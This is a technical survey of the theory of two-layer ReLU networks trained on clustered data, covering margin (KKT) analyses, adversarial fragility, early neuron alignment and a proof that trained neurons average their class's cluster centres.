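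One can solve the KKT equations by hand if the centres are exactly orthogonal, the data has no noise, the network has trained biases, and k is far below d. If a positive neuron had a zero or negative bias, any negative-class centre in its weight vector would push its input at that centre below the threshold. But an example can't appear in the weight vector of a neuron that is inactive on it. Only positive-class terms would remain, and these make the bias positive, which is a contradiction unless the neuron is zero. So a nonzero positive neuron has a positive bias and is active at every positive centre, and its weight vector contains all of them. Their coefficients are equal because each centre has a margin of exactly 1. The weight vector therefore points in the direction of the class average, apart from small negative-class terms. With d = 3,072 and five clusters per class, the coefficients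 of those terms are less than 0.2% as large as the positive-class coefficients.

This argument excludes the thresholded per-cluster network. The bias and weight equations contain the same λ_i, but a neuron's input at one of its own centres is about d times the corresponding λ_i. A threshold at half the signal would therefore need a negative bias far larger than the equations allow. Without biases, however, the per-cluster sum is also a KKT point, because each of its neurons is exactly at its threshold on the other clusters and s_ir can be zero there. The margin theorem alone then can't determine which of the two networks training will reach.

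A result on data privacy also shows that the KKT conditions preserve little about the separate clusters. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, studied attacks that use these conditions to reconstruct training examples from a network's weights. They proved that the equations for the weights still hold if one merges two examples with the same label and the same active neurons into a weighted average. In the averaged network, all the centres of a class can be merged this way, so the weights would satisfy the same equations if each class were a single point.

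### Nearly orthogonal training points

Real training sets are noisy and only approximately orthogonal, so a general proof can't solve the equations exactly. The 2022 theorem of Vardi and colleagues shows instead that every solution is non-robust. It assumes n training points of length √d, with inner products of at most p between any two of them, where

n ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1))

If each class contains at least a fraction c of the training points, then for every KKT point, whatever the width of the network, a single vector z = η Σ_i y_i x_i can flip the classification of every training example. Subtracting z from any positive example brings the output to −1 or below, and adding it to any negative example brings the output to +1 or above. The length of z is at most of order √(d/(c²n)), whereas a network with one thresholded neuron per training point withstands perturbations of order √d.

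The proof for a positive example has three steps:

1. Every training example has a margin of exactly 1. If one had a larger margin, its λ_i would be zero, and its output would have to come from overlaps with other examples. Some other example would then need an unusually large λ, which would raise that example's own margin above 1 and so force its λ to be zero.
2. Subtracting z doesn't increase the input to any positive neuron. Each example in the neuron's weight vector has an inner product of d with itself, which outweighs its overlaps with all the others.
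3. Subtracting z raises the input to every negative neuron. Some of these neurons may begin below their thresholds, but the KKT equations allow them to be only slightly below. A short first part of the movement brings them all to their thresholds, and the rest lowers the network's output by at least 2, from 1 to −1.

The third step would fail for the thresholded per-cluster network, whose negative neurons begin far below their thresholds. Vardi and colleagues illustrate the difference with d orthogonal training points, half of them in each class. The network with thresholds withstands perturbations of length up to √d/2. Removing the thresholds and halving the weights keeps all margins at 1 and makes ‖θ‖ smaller, but a perturbation of length 2√2 then changes the classification. At d = 3,072, these lengths are 27.7 with thresholds and 2.8 without.

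The limit on n is strict. At d = 3,072, it allows 1,024 orthogonal points but fewer than ten random ones, because random points are not exactly orthogonal. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues went well beyond this limit, training networks on up to d^1.5 random points, with d between 100 and 1,000. After training, at least 92% of the points had margins within 10% of the smallest, and one perturbation much shorter than √d changed the classification of all of these points. Varying the width between 100 and 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

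### From training points to clusters

The 2022 theorem covers only the training examples and requires fewer of them than dimensions, which leaves open the possibility that the fragility comes from having too little data. Frei and colleagues removed both restrictions by requiring the cluster centres, rather than the individual examples, to be nearly orthogonal. Their theorem needs only about k·ln²d training examples, enough to include every cluster. It also allows far more than d examples, because its upper limit on their number grows faster than any fixed power of d.

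Under these conditions, every KKT point classifies almost all new examples correctly but is vulnerable to a small adversarial perturbation. The perturbation has the same direction as the attack on the averaged network, and its length is at most of order √(d/(c²k)), where c is now the smaller class's share of the clusters. With balanced classes, this is again of order √(d/k). Since the direction depends only on the data distribution, the same perturbation works on every network that gradient flow could reach, and an attacker who knows the cluster centres can construct it without seeing the network.

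The network's clean accuracy and its vulnerability to attack both rest on one fact about the KKT equations. Frei and colleagues show that when the coefficients of each cluster's examples are summed over all the positive neurons, the totals are of the same order for all positive clusters, and likewise for negative clusters and negative neurons. The neurons of each class therefore respond sizeably to a new example from any of that class's clusters, which gives clean accuracy. The output is also sensitive to movement along all k centres at once. At a typical example the output is at most of constant size, and a movement of length s in the attack direction changes it by at least a constant times s·√(c²k/d). Dividing the size of the output by the change per unit length gives the length of the attack.

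The sums run over all the neurons of a class, so they don't determine how the clusters are distributed among individual neurons. One neuron that covers five clusters can give the same totals as five neurons that cover one each. The theorem therefore establishes fragility but not feature averaging.

The overlap allowed between clusters is also small. With ten clusters, orthogonal centres and noise of standard deviation 1, the assumption holds only when d is at least about 51 million. If the noise has a total length of about 1, about 3,400 dimensions are enough. These thresholds are high because the proof uses generous safety factors, and the experiments on random points suggest that the effect appears at much lower d. Still, the theorem doesn't formally cover the simulations with d = 3,072.

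Frei and colleagues also compare the trained network with the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example. When the noise is that small, both classify new examples almost perfectly, but changing the nearest-neighbour answer takes a perturbation of order √d. The training set therefore contains enough information for a robust classifier.

### Is the limit too far away to matter?

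All these results describe the limit of infinitely long training, which networks approach very slowly. Lyu and Li proved that for L = 2 the loss falls like 1/(t ln t), while the length of θ grows only like √(ln t). Increasing the training time from a thousand to a million units therefore lengthens the weights by about 40%. When they trained networks on handwritten digits for 10,000 epochs, the normalised margin reached 0.00018 at a constant learning rate and 0.0012 when they raised the rate as the loss fell. Vardi and colleagues also had to keep raising the learning rate to bring the loss below 10⁻³⁰. For linear classifiers, the distance to the limiting direction generally shrinks like 1/ln t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps.

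Li and colleagues raise this objection against the KKT approach. They also note that the margin theorem starts from a network that already fits the data, whereas their proof covers a finite number of steps of gradient descent from a small initialisation.

The objection is only partly convincing. A network can be fragile without reaching the exact limiting direction. If the coefficients of the centres in an averaged network were off by 10%, the length of the attack would change by about 10%, and the achievable radius would still be about twice as large. But the margin theorem doesn't rule out that a network enters a robust stage and stays there for as long as anyone trains it. Lyu and Li show that gradient flow comes near a KKT point after a finite time, but they draw no conclusion about robustness at that time. Settling the question requires an analysis of the training path.

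### Two points and two neurons

Smorodinsky and colleagues followed the path exactly in a case small enough to calculate. The input is a single number, the training set consists of x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1, and the network is

f(x) = ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂)

The KKT equations have only one solution up to scale, with w₁ = b₁ = b₂ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.5. Its decision boundary is at 0, which is as far from both points as possible. Gradient descent approaches this solution too, but for almost every starting point with a loss below 0.5, the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only like 1/ln t.

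After an early phase, each neuron is active on only one of the two points, and its weight and bias then change by equal amounts. The boundary lies at

x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights and is almost never zero. The boundary therefore moves towards 0 only as the denominator grows, and the denominator grows like ln t. In about 10% of the successful runs from a standard random initialisation, the constant is at least 1. In those runs, bringing the boundary within 0.01 of the optimum requires a denominator of about 100, which takes roughly 10⁴³ steps to reach.

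This slow rate causes only a modest loss of robustness, though Smorodinsky and colleagues are right to call it prohibitively slow if the last percent matters. For starting weights w₁ = 2.85 and w₂ = −0.25 with zero biases, the formula puts the boundary about 0.09 from the optimum after a million steps at a learning rate of 0.3, so the robust radius is 91% of the best possible. The lower bound they prove for such starting points guarantees only that the error is at least about 0.01 at that time.

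The two-point network ends up robust because each class contains a single point, so there is nothing to average and the smallest-norm weights are also the most robust. Longer training brings this network closer to the best boundary. When each class has several clusters, the smallest-norm weights combine them, and the network that training converges to is fragile. With ten clusters, the averaged network that solves the KKT equations has a robust radius 2.2 times too small, and longer training can't correct this.

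## The first steps of training: how neurons turn towards the class average

At the start of training, every neuron points in a random direction unrelated to the clusters. In the setting of Li and colleagues, a single gradient step turns nearly all of them towards their class averages. The short calculation that explains this depends on the initial weights being tiny.

### The first update of a positive neuron

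Call w·x + b the neuron's response to an example x. The neuron is active on x if the response is positive, and only the examples on which it is active change its weights. With tiny initial weights, the network's output is close to zero on every input, so each example has a weight 1/(1 + e^q) of about ½ in the gradient. The first update of a positive neuron is therefore

w(1) ≈ w(0) + (η/2nm) · (sum of the active positive examples − sum of the active negative examples)

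For a negative neuron, the two signs are reversed.

The effect on the response to an example x depends on the inner products between x and the examples in these sums. Two examples from the same cluster share a centre, so their inner product is about d, here 3,072. For examples from different clusters, it is much closer to zero, typically about √(3d), or 96, in magnitude, and can be positive or negative. So only the examples from x's own cluster have much effect. If A of them are active, the response to x rises by about ηdA/(2nm) when x is positive and falls by the same amount when x is negative.

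The main simulation by Li and colleagues uses k = 10, d = 3,072, m = 5, n = 1,000, a learning rate of 0.001 and initial weights and biases with standard deviation σ = 0.00001. Each cluster then has about 100 training examples, and on average half of them activate a given neuron. With A = 50, the first update changes the response by 0.015. The initial response has a typical size of σ√(2d), or 0.0008, so the update is about 20 times as large. The bias changes by only about 0.00001. After one step, a typical positive neuron has a response of about +0.015 to positive examples and −0.015 to negative ones, whatever its initial direction.

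The share of a cluster that activates a neuron varies a lot, however. The neuron's response to an example is w·μ_j, which is the same for the whole cluster, plus w·ξ, which differs between examples. The noise ξ is as long as the centre μ_j, so the two terms have the same typical size and the active share is equally likely to be anything between 0% and 100%. When only 2% or 3% of a positive cluster is active, the first update is too weak to activate the rest. By a rough calculation, about 4% of the positive examples still fail to activate a given positive neuron after the first step.

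Exceptions are rarer for negative examples, at about 0.3%. If a large share of a negative cluster activates the neuron, the update pushes the neuron's response far below zero. If only a small share does, most of the cluster was already inactive and stays inactive.

In the second step, nearly all 100 examples of each positive cluster contribute to the neuron's update with nearly equal weight, and almost no negative examples contribute. Each positive cluster raises the neuron's response to its own examples by about 0.03. The unequal first step left differences of up to 0.03 between the responses to different clusters, but these soon matter little because the responses grow to about 1.7 within the 100 simulated steps.

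### How small the initial weights must be

With half of each cluster active, the first update changes the response by ηd/(4km), whatever the number of training examples. The initial response is about σ√(2d). The two are equal when

σ = η√d / (4√2·km)

which is 0.0002 in the simulation. "Small" initial weights are therefore small relative to the learning rate.

| Initial scale σ | Typical initial response | Relative to the first update |
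|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 (the simulation) | 0.0008 | 0.05 |
| 0.0001 | 0.008 | 0.5 |
| 0.0002 | 0.016 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.08 | 5 |
| 0.026 (a common default, √(2/d)) | 2.0 | 130 |

When σ is above 0.0002, the random initial weights outweigh the first step. Later steps can still overcome them, because the points in each positive cluster that activate the neuron keep pulling it towards that cluster. But the initial weights remain part of the weight vector. At σ = 0.001 they have a length of 0.055, while the part learned in 100 steps has a length of about 0.07, so the neuron would still point well away from its class average. Li and colleagues also find in their experiments that feature averaging depends on a small initial scale.

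The proof needs a much smaller initialization scale σ than the stated assumption requires. The assumption limits the variance σ² to the order of η/k⁵, which allows σ up to about 0.0001 with the values of the simulation. But a lemma in the appendix requires every initial response to be at most η√d/(nm). Its derivation bounds the response by the length of the weight vector times the length of the input, and this bound is small enough only if σ is at most about η/(6nm√d), or 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ with the same values. The simulation uses a σ about 17,000 times larger than this limit.

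A sharper estimate of the responses wouldn't close this gap. The theorem also limits the learning rate to the order of 1/d², or 10⁻⁷ at this dimension. At that learning rate, the limit on the variance allows σ = 10⁻⁶, which makes the initial response about 50 times as large as the first update. This ratio grows like √(d/k) at the upper end of the permitted range, so adjusting the constants wouldn't close the gap either.

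The lemma about the first step therefore doesn't follow from the assumption as stated, but a stricter limit on σ fixes this. Multiplying all the initial weights and biases by the same small number doesn't change which examples activate which neurons, so the rest of the argument still holds. The argument also has slack, because it needs only n/(3km²) active examples in each cluster, about one in 75 here, although the theorem assumes far more training data than the simulation uses.

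### The alignment phase in gradient flow

Gradient flow is continuous, so it has no first step, but neurons can still turn before the network starts to fit the data. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly first described this early phase in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (2018). They trained networks with 200 hidden neurons to fit five points on a line. From small initial weights, the networks usually arrived at simple linear interpolation, although they could have represented far more complicated functions. The neurons had moved into a few groups while the loss was still almost constant.

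Suppose training changes both layers, and each neuron's outer weight starts out as large as the length of its weight vector. For a positive neuron with direction u = w/‖w‖, define the pull of the data as

D(u) = (1/2n) · Σ y_i x_i, summed over the examples on which the neuron is active

As long as the network's output is close to zero, the direction and length of the weight vector follow

du/dt = D(u) − (D(u)·u)u and d ln‖w‖/dt = D(u)·u

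The length doesn't appear on the right-hand side of either equation, so how fast the direction turns doesn't depend on how small the weights are. The length grows exponentially from its starting value λ, and it takes time proportional to ln(1/λ) to reach about 1. If λ is small enough, the direction settles long before then.

The neuron stops turning when the pull D(u) lies along the neuron's direction u. Maennel and colleagues call such directions extremal vectors, and define them as the strict local maxima and minima of u·D(u) among vectors of length 1. They depend on the training data but not on the number of neurons.

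Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, proved a version of this description that gives explicit times and covers the logistic loss. For a constant ε below ⅓ and a sufficiently small λ, nearly every neuron either points along an extremal vector or has become inactive on all the data by time ε·ln(1/λ) divided by the largest possible pull. Up to that time, each neuron's outer weight grows by at most a factor of λ^(−2ε), which is about 16 for λ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.1, so the weights are still tiny. The theorem assumes that the data are in general position, without exact coincidences such as perfect orthogonality, and that u·D(u) has no saddle points.

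There are usually few extremal vectors. Boursier and Flammarion note that earlier papers with a complete analysis of training find only one or two, except for a single paper that finds four. Losing the other directions can also prevent the network from ever fitting all the training points. Boursier and Flammarion construct a simple dataset on which this happens under gradient flow from small initial weights, even with infinitely many neurons.

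Li and colleagues fix the second layer of their network, which speeds up the turning. The weight vector then moves by D(u)/m per unit of time, whatever its length, so a shorter vector turns faster. When the initial weights are small enough, one ordinary gradient step completes the alignment phase.

### Why noisy clusters make averaging easier

A neuron turns towards the class average only if every cluster of its class contributes to its gradient. This condition is much stricter when the data have no noise. Suppose each cluster consists of its centre alone, the centres are orthogonal, and the neurons have no biases. Moving a neuron towards one centre then doesn't change its response to any other. A positive neuron that starts inactive on a positive centre therefore never gets a gradient from it, and ends up pointing at the average of only the positive centres on which it started active. With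 five positive clusters, only one positive neuron in 32 starts active on all of them.

Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks*, analysed the whole course of training both layers with squared error on orthogonal inputs. They proved that the network ends up equivalent to one with two neurons. One neuron points along the sum of the inputs with positive labels and the other along the sum of those with negative labels, with each input weighted by the size of its label. If all labels are +1 or −1, these are the directions of the class averages. The proof requires at least one neuron of each sign that starts active on all the inputs of its class. With random initial weights, this takes a number of neurons exponential in the number of inputs.

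The other neurons do not undermine this result because they grow more slowly. An aligned neuron grows exponentially at a rate equal to the length of its pull, which increases with the number of inputs on which the neuron is active. The fully active neurons therefore grow fastest and fit the labels while the rest are still small. But the difference in growth rates can be slight. With five inputs of equal length and equal labels, a neuron that is inactive on one of them grows at 89% of the full rate. If this neuron and a fully active one both start at a length of 10⁻⁶, its length is about a quarter when the fully active neuron's length reaches 1. This helps to explain why the initial scale in the proof must shrink exponentially with the number of inputs.

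As an illustration, Boursier and colleagues train a network of 60 neurons on two orthogonal inputs. The loss stays almost constant for about 5,000 steps while the neurons gather in two directions. The network then quickly fits the positive label, and the loss stays on a second plateau until about step 11,000, when the neurons for the negative label have grown large enough to affect the loss.

When the second layer is fixed, all neurons grow at similar speeds, so there is no such race. If the data were noiseless cluster centres and the neurons had no biases, the five positive neurons in Li and colleagues' simulation would end up at averages of different random sets of clusters. Training the biases would slowly correct this. Positive examples that activate a positive neuron raise its bias a little at every step, and a typical neuron would take about 20 steps to become active on a centre it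 had missed.

Noise solves the problem sooner, because a neuron has a 50% chance of starting inactive on a single centre but only about a 1% chance of starting inactive on all 100 examples of a noisy cluster. It therefore has about a 95% chance of starting active on at least one example in each of the five positive clusters, compared with 3% for the bare centres. One active example pulls the neuron only weakly, but in the right direction for the whole cluster, because all the examples share the same centre.

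Even if a neuron misses a cluster completely at first, it soon activates on some of the cluster's examples. As the other clusters lengthen the weight vector, its inner product with each example's noise also grows in magnitude, with a random sign. After two or three steps, this inner product typically exceeds 0.002 in magnitude, while the neuron's response to the missed cluster's centre is about −0.0014. The noise is then enough to activate the neuron on some of the cluster's examples, which begin to pull the weight vector towards them.

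### The conjecture of Min and Vidal

Min and Vidal, who train both layers, based their conjecture about the averaged network on this early alignment. They measure the distance between the trained network f and the averaged one as the largest difference between c·f(x) and f_avg(x) over all inputs x of a fixed length, with the positive factor c chosen to make that difference as small as possible. They conjecture that this distance is close to zero after long enough training. Because the distance covers every input direction, including those an attacker would choose, a small value means that the trained network shares the averaged network's weakness.

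They reason that during the alignment phase, every centre on which a ReLU neuron is active pulls on it with the same weight, whether the neuron points almost directly at the centre or is nearly perpendicular to it. A neuron that leans towards one cluster therefore gets no extra pull from that cluster. With other activation functions, the weights can depend on the angle, and a neuron can align with a single cluster.

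Min and Vidal proved part of this for a training set that consists of the exact centres. Whenever a positive neuron is at a certain small angle to the class average during the alignment phase, the angle is shrinking, so a neuron that gets this close stays at least that close for the rest of the phase. The theorem doesn't show that neurons get this close, and on exact centres most of them don't, because they start inactive on some of the positive centres.

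Their experiments fill part of the gap. They trained networks with 2,000 neurons on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, six of them labelled positive. The initial weights had a standard deviation of 10⁻⁷. They ran stochastic gradient descent for 200,000 passes through the data and repeated the training ten times at each noise level. The estimated distance to the averaged network was small and increased slightly with the noise. In the network they examined more closely, every neuron that contributed much to the output pointed at one of the two class averages. The result was similar with 20 clusters.

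These networks are wide enough for the race between neurons to work. About 1,000 neurons are positive, and one in 64 of them, or about 16, starts active on all six positive centres. Li and colleagues' simulation has only five positive neurons, so it may not have any that start this way. Their theorem fixes the second layer, which removes the race, and relies on the noise instead. It shows that every neuron ends up near its class average, not just the few that dominate the output.

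### When the examples of a class resemble each other

The alignment argument is simpler if any two inputs with the same label have a positive inner product and any two with different labels have a negative one, as Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) assume in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*. If a positive neuron is active on a single positive example, the pull from that example also raises the neuron's response to every other positive example and lowers its response to every negative one. It is enough for one neuron of each sign to start active on some example of its own class, which almost always happens with random initial weights.

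With two classes, no biases and a small, balanced initialisation, the class averages are the only extremal vectors. The positive class average attracts positive neurons and repels negative ones, and the negative class average does the reverse. Unless a neuron starts exactly in the direction that repels it, it either turns towards its own class average or becomes inactive on all the data and stops moving.

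From then on, the remaining positive neurons are active on all the positive examples and on none of the negative ones. The two groups of neurons train independently, each like a linear network on a single class. Over a long time, their directions drift from the class average to the direction that maximizes the smallest response within the class. When the centres are orthogonal and of equal length, these two directions are the same, so the neurons would keep pointing along the class average.

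Min and colleagues use this result to explain neural collapse, a pattern researchers have observed in trained classifiers, where the last hidden layer's outputs become nearly identical within each class and move far apart between classes. The collapse is less complete in the two-layer network, where the hidden outputs for a class lie on a single line and can differ only in their position along it. If a class contained several clusters, the hidden layer would therefore keep only one number about each input and lose most of the information about which cluster it came from.

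Exactly orthogonal clusters don't satisfy the assumption. The inner product between two centres in the same class is zero, and noise makes the inner products between examples from different clusters positive or negative at random. Subtracting the mean of all the data doesn't help, since it gives every pair of centres, including pairs from the same class, a slightly negative inner product.

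## The rest of training: the proof that the weights stay averaged

After the first few steps, nearly every neuron points roughly at its class average, but the network has barely begun to fit the data. Later steps could still undo the averaging, for example if a neuron slightly more aligned with one cluster kept increasing that difference until the other clusters hardly mattered. Li and colleagues prove that under their assumptions the neurons instead keep growing along their class average throughout the part of training that the proof covers.

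### What the theorem states

The main result, Theorem 4.5 of their paper, applies to networks with a fixed second layer and to data from the model described earlier. Its other assumptions are all stated in terms of k, the number of clusters.

| Quantity | Assumption | Role in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension d | at least of order k¹⁰ | keeps overlaps between clusters small, even in sums over many examples |
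| Training examples n | at least of order k⁷, at most e to a multiple of ln² d | gives all clusters nearly the same size, without letting very unusual noise into the training set |
| Neurons per class m | of order k | leaves room for one neuron per cluster |
| Learning rate η | at most of order 1/d² | prevents any single step from changing a response much |
| Initial variance σ² | at most of order η/k⁵ | lets the first step outweigh the random start |

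As the analysis of the first update showed, the proof really needs a smaller start than the last row allows. With that correction, the theorem covers every number of steps T from about 1/η up to about e^√k, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. It has three conclusions:

1. Clean accuracy is nearly perfect. The error is at most e^(−a·ln² d) for some constant a > 0, which shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/d.
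2. There is a single number λ, at least of constant size, such that every neuron's weight vector is close to λ·Σ μ_j/d, where the sum runs over the centres of the neuron's own class. The distance between the two vectors is vanishingly small compared with 1/√d, and all the biases go to zero.
3. Robust accuracy at a radius of order √(d/k) is nearly zero, with the same kind of bound as for the clean error.

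The second conclusion is useful because it is precise. Inputs have length of order √d, so an error much smaller than 1/√d in a weight vector changes the neuron's response to any input by a vanishing amount. The response to a centre of the neuron's own class is about λ, which doesn't vanish.

The only randomness is in the training data and the starting weights. If these are typical, the conclusions hold at every step in the window. But the proof gives only a weak bound on the chance that they are not typical. One term in the bound is m^(−0.01), which goes to zero as m grows but stays above one half until m reaches 2¹⁰⁰.

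Theorem 4.6, a corollary, extends the result from the weights to the network's output. The largest difference between the trained network's output and (λ/d)·f_avg, over all inputs of length √d, goes to zero. The proof is short because a ReLU never enlarges the difference between two responses. The corollary covers every direction in input space, including those an attacker would choose.

This is the first half of Min and Vidal's conjecture, except that they multiply the trained network by a scale factor, whereas Li and colleagues multiply the averaged network, f_avg, by λ. Since λ is at least of constant size, dividing by it recovers the original form. Without this lower bound, a network whose outputs were all close to zero would trivially satisfy Li and colleagues' version, because a tiny multiple of f_avg is also close to zero.

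The settings also differ. Min and Vidal's conjecture is about gradient flow on both layers of a wide network, with little noise in the clusters. Theorem 4.6 is about gradient descent on the first layer alone, with about k neurons per class and noise vectors as long as the cluster centres. In a 2025 poster, Min and Vidal list the theorem among the known proofs that ReLU networks are vulnerable on these data.

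### Splitting a weight vector into its sources

Every gradient step adds multiples of training inputs to a weight vector, and every input is a centre plus noise. After t steps, a neuron's weight vector therefore has the form

w(t) = w(0) + Σ_j λ_j(t)·μ_j/‖μ_j‖² + Σ_i ν_i(t)·ξ_i/‖ξ_i‖²

The first sum runs over the k clusters and the second over the n training examples. All the coefficients start at zero. (The λ_j are unrelated to the multipliers in the KKT conditions.) With this scaling, λ_j is the neuron's response to the centre μ_j, and ν_i is its extra response to the noise in example i, apart from small overlaps. So its response to training example i from cluster j is about λ_j + ν_i.

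If there are more examples than dimensions, different sets of coefficients can give the same weight vector. Li and colleagues remove this ambiguity by defining the coefficients through their updates. Let g_i = 1/(1 + e^(q_i)) be the weight of example i in the gradient, where q_i is its margin. For a positive neuron and a positive cluster j, the updates are

λ_j(t+1) = λ_j(t) + (ηd/(nm)) · (sum of g_i over the examples of cluster j on which the neuron is active)

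ν_i(t+1) = ν_i(t) + (η‖ξ_i‖²/(nm)) · g_i, if the neuron is active on example i

For negative clusters, the plus signs become minus signs, and for negative neurons, all the signs flip. A neuron's coefficients for its own class therefore never decrease, and its coefficients for the other class never rise above zero.

Because the same weights g_i appear in both updates and the squared noise length ‖ξ_i‖² is close to d, λ_j is always close to the sum of the ν_i in its cluster. In Li and colleagues' simulation, which has about 100 examples per cluster, each ν_i is about 1% as large as λ_j. About 99% of an example's margin comes from what the network has learned about its cluster, and the other 1% comes from memorised noise.

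The memorised noise turns the weight vector more than you would expect from this 1%, because a positive neuron accumulates noise from all 500 positive examples. These contributions are nearly orthogonal, so their sum is about one tenth as long as the cluster part. In general the ratio is √(k/n), which is one reason the theorem requires so many examples.

The decomposition leaves two difficulties. The weights g_i change throughout training, and the examples that enter the sums depend on which neurons are active. If all the g_i stayed nearly equal and every neuron stayed active on every example in its class, all the own-class coefficients λ_j would grow together and a single number would describe them.

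### Why the margins stay balanced

An example whose margin falls behind gets a larger weight in the gradient, so its margin grows faster until it catches up. Suppose two examples have margins of 1.7 and 1.6. Their gradient weights are 0.154 and 0.168, so the second has about 9% more influence on the next step. When both margins are positive and differ by Δ, the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller is between e^(Δ/2) and e^Δ.

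Two examples from the same cluster have the same λ_j part of the margin, so their margins can differ only through the memorised noise. At equal gradient weight, the example with longer noise gains slightly more margin per step. It stops gaining more once the other example's larger gradient weight makes up for the difference in noise length.

Li and colleagues turn this into a proof with an error term ε, which covers the unevenness of the cluster sizes and the overlaps between inputs. Under the theorem's assumptions, ε shrinks faster than k^(−2.5). They show that the gap between two examples of the same cluster, apart from a small approximation error, never exceeds 5ε:

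- While the gap is below 4ε, a single step can't raise it above 5ε, because the learning rate is too small.
- Once the gap is above 4ε, the lagging example's weight exceeds the leading one's by at least a factor of 1 + ε. This outweighs any difference in noise length, so the gap can't grow.

The same argument works for examples from different clusters, with a bound of 63ε. This bound is larger because a whole cluster now has to catch up with another, and the gradient weights inside each cluster already differ by up to 14ε. The two bounds imply that the gradient weights of any two training examples, whatever their labels, differ by a factor of at most 1 + 130ε.

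Niladri Chatterji and Philip Long introduced this proof method in 2021 for linear classifiers that fit noisy data. Yiwen Kou and colleagues extended it in 2023 to convolutional ReLU networks with a single feature, and Li and colleagues then extended it to many clusters.

The balancing reduces the effect of unequal cluster sizes. In the simulation, cluster sizes vary by about 10 around the mean of 100. If the gradient weights stayed equal, a cluster with 110 examples would have a coefficient 10% larger than one with 100. But the larger cluster's margins rise sooner, which reduces the gradient weights of its examples, and after 100 steps its coefficient is only about 5% larger.

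### Why every neuron stays active on its class

For a neuron to stay active on an example, its response must not fall below zero. As in the first update, a positive neuron's response to an example x from a positive cluster is raised by the other examples in that cluster. Examples from the other positive clusters have a much smaller effect, which can raise or lower the response.

In the simulation, the 100 examples in x's own cluster have inner products of 3,072 with x, which add up to about 307,000. The 400 examples from the other positive clusters contribute a total of about 11,000, which can be positive or negative. The response to x therefore rises in practically every step, as long as the examples have similar weights in the gradient. For the other clusters to lower the response, their gradient weights would typically have to be about 27 times as large as those of x's own cluster, which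 would require a margin gap of more than 3.

This argument relies on balanced margins, but the argument for balanced margins assumed that every neuron is active on all the examples of its class. Otherwise, an example with a smaller margin might not get its larger push. Li and colleagues avoid this circularity by proving both properties together by induction. Both hold after the first step. If both hold up to step t, the balanced weights keep the neurons active in step t + 1, and the active neurons keep the margins balanced.

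As a result, all m neurons of a class get exactly the same update from every example of that class. Any differences left over from initialization and the first step stay about the same size while the coefficients grow. The network then behaves almost as if it had only two neurons, whatever its width.

### How fast the coefficients grow

With balanced margins and active neurons, one equation describes all the own-class coefficients. A cluster has about n/k examples, and each contributes ηd/(nm) times its gradient weight. The margin is close to λ, so the weight is 1/(1 + e^λ). In continuous time,

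dλ/dt = (ηd/(mk)) / (1 + e^λ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^λ and integrating from λ = 0 gives

λ + e^λ = 1 + (ηd/(mk))·t

In the simulation, η = 0.001, d = 3,072, m = 5 and k = 10, so ηd/(mk) is 0.0614. After 100 steps the right-hand side is 7.14. Since 1.695 + e^1.695 is also 7.14, λ is about 1.7.

The next table continues the calculation beyond the 100 steps of the simulation.

| Steps | λ | Weight of each example in the gradient | Average loss |
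|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 4.07 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 6.41 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.03 | 0.000016 | 0.000016 |

At first λ grows almost in proportion to time. Once e^λ dominates the left-hand side, λ is close to ln(ηdt/(mk)), and each tenfold increase in training time adds only about 2.3 to λ. Li and colleagues describe the growth as log(ηt), which leaves out the factor d/(mk). In the simulation this factor is 61, and without it the formula would give a negative λ at step 100.

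The rigorous bounds on λ are looser, ranging from ln(ηT)/4 to 4·ln(T + 1). After a million steps at the simulation's learning rate, they give a range of 1.7 to 55, while the equation gives 11. The bounds on the ratios between coefficients are much tighter. For any two neurons, and any two clusters from those neurons' own classes, the coefficients differ by a factor of at most 1 + 204ε. To show this, the proof compares the coefficients' increments instead of their totals. If two coefficients gain nearly equal amounts in every step after the first, their totals are nearly equal too, however fast they grow.

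### The other class and the biases

A positive neuron also has coefficients for the negative clusters, and these must stay small for the weight vector to stay close to its own class average. Such a coefficient can change only while at least one example of the negative cluster activates the neuron, and each change lowers it. Once it is slightly below zero, the ReLU outputs zero on the whole cluster, so the cluster contributes no gradient and the coefficient stops changing. In the proof, the neuron can be active on the cluster only while the coefficient is above −2ε/3, and one step lowers it by at most ε/3, so it never falls below −ε.

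In the simulation, the noise is too strong for the coefficient to stop falling so early. By step 100, a positive neuron's weight vector has a length of about 0.07, so the noise in a negative example changes the neuron's response by about 0.07 in either direction. A coefficient of −0.015, typical after the first step, can't keep the neuron inactive on all the examples of the cluster. The examples on which it is still active push the coefficient lower. It settles, by a rough calculation, at about 6% of the size of the own-class coefficients, or −0.1 at step 100. The neuron is then still active on about 6% of the negative examples. Under the theorem's assumptions, d is so much larger than k that this effect disappears in the limit.

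These negative coefficients, the memorised noise and the unequal cluster sizes together leave a typical neuron about 7° from its class average after 100 steps. This agrees with the angles Li and colleagues measured between the neurons and the centres. Each neuron is about equally aligned with all five centres of its own class, and much less aligned with the other five.

The biases barely move. Each example changes the bias only in proportion to its gradient weight, whereas its effect on λ_j has an extra factor of d. After 100 steps, the bias of a positive neuron is about 0.003, compared with a response of 1.7 to its own centres. The per-cluster network would need negative biases about half the size of that response. Training instead raises the biases, because active examples of a neuron's own class increase its bias and few examples of the other class decrease it.

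### From the weights to the two accuracies

A new example from a positive cluster has the form x = μ_j + ξ, where μ_j is the cluster's centre and ξ is noise. Each positive neuron responds to the centre with a value of about λ. The noise has only a small effect, at most ε/6 for all neurons at once, except with probability at most 2n·d^(−ln(d)/2). This is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ at d = 3,072 and n = 1,000. The negative neurons output almost nothing, so the network outputs a value close to λ and classifies the example correctly.

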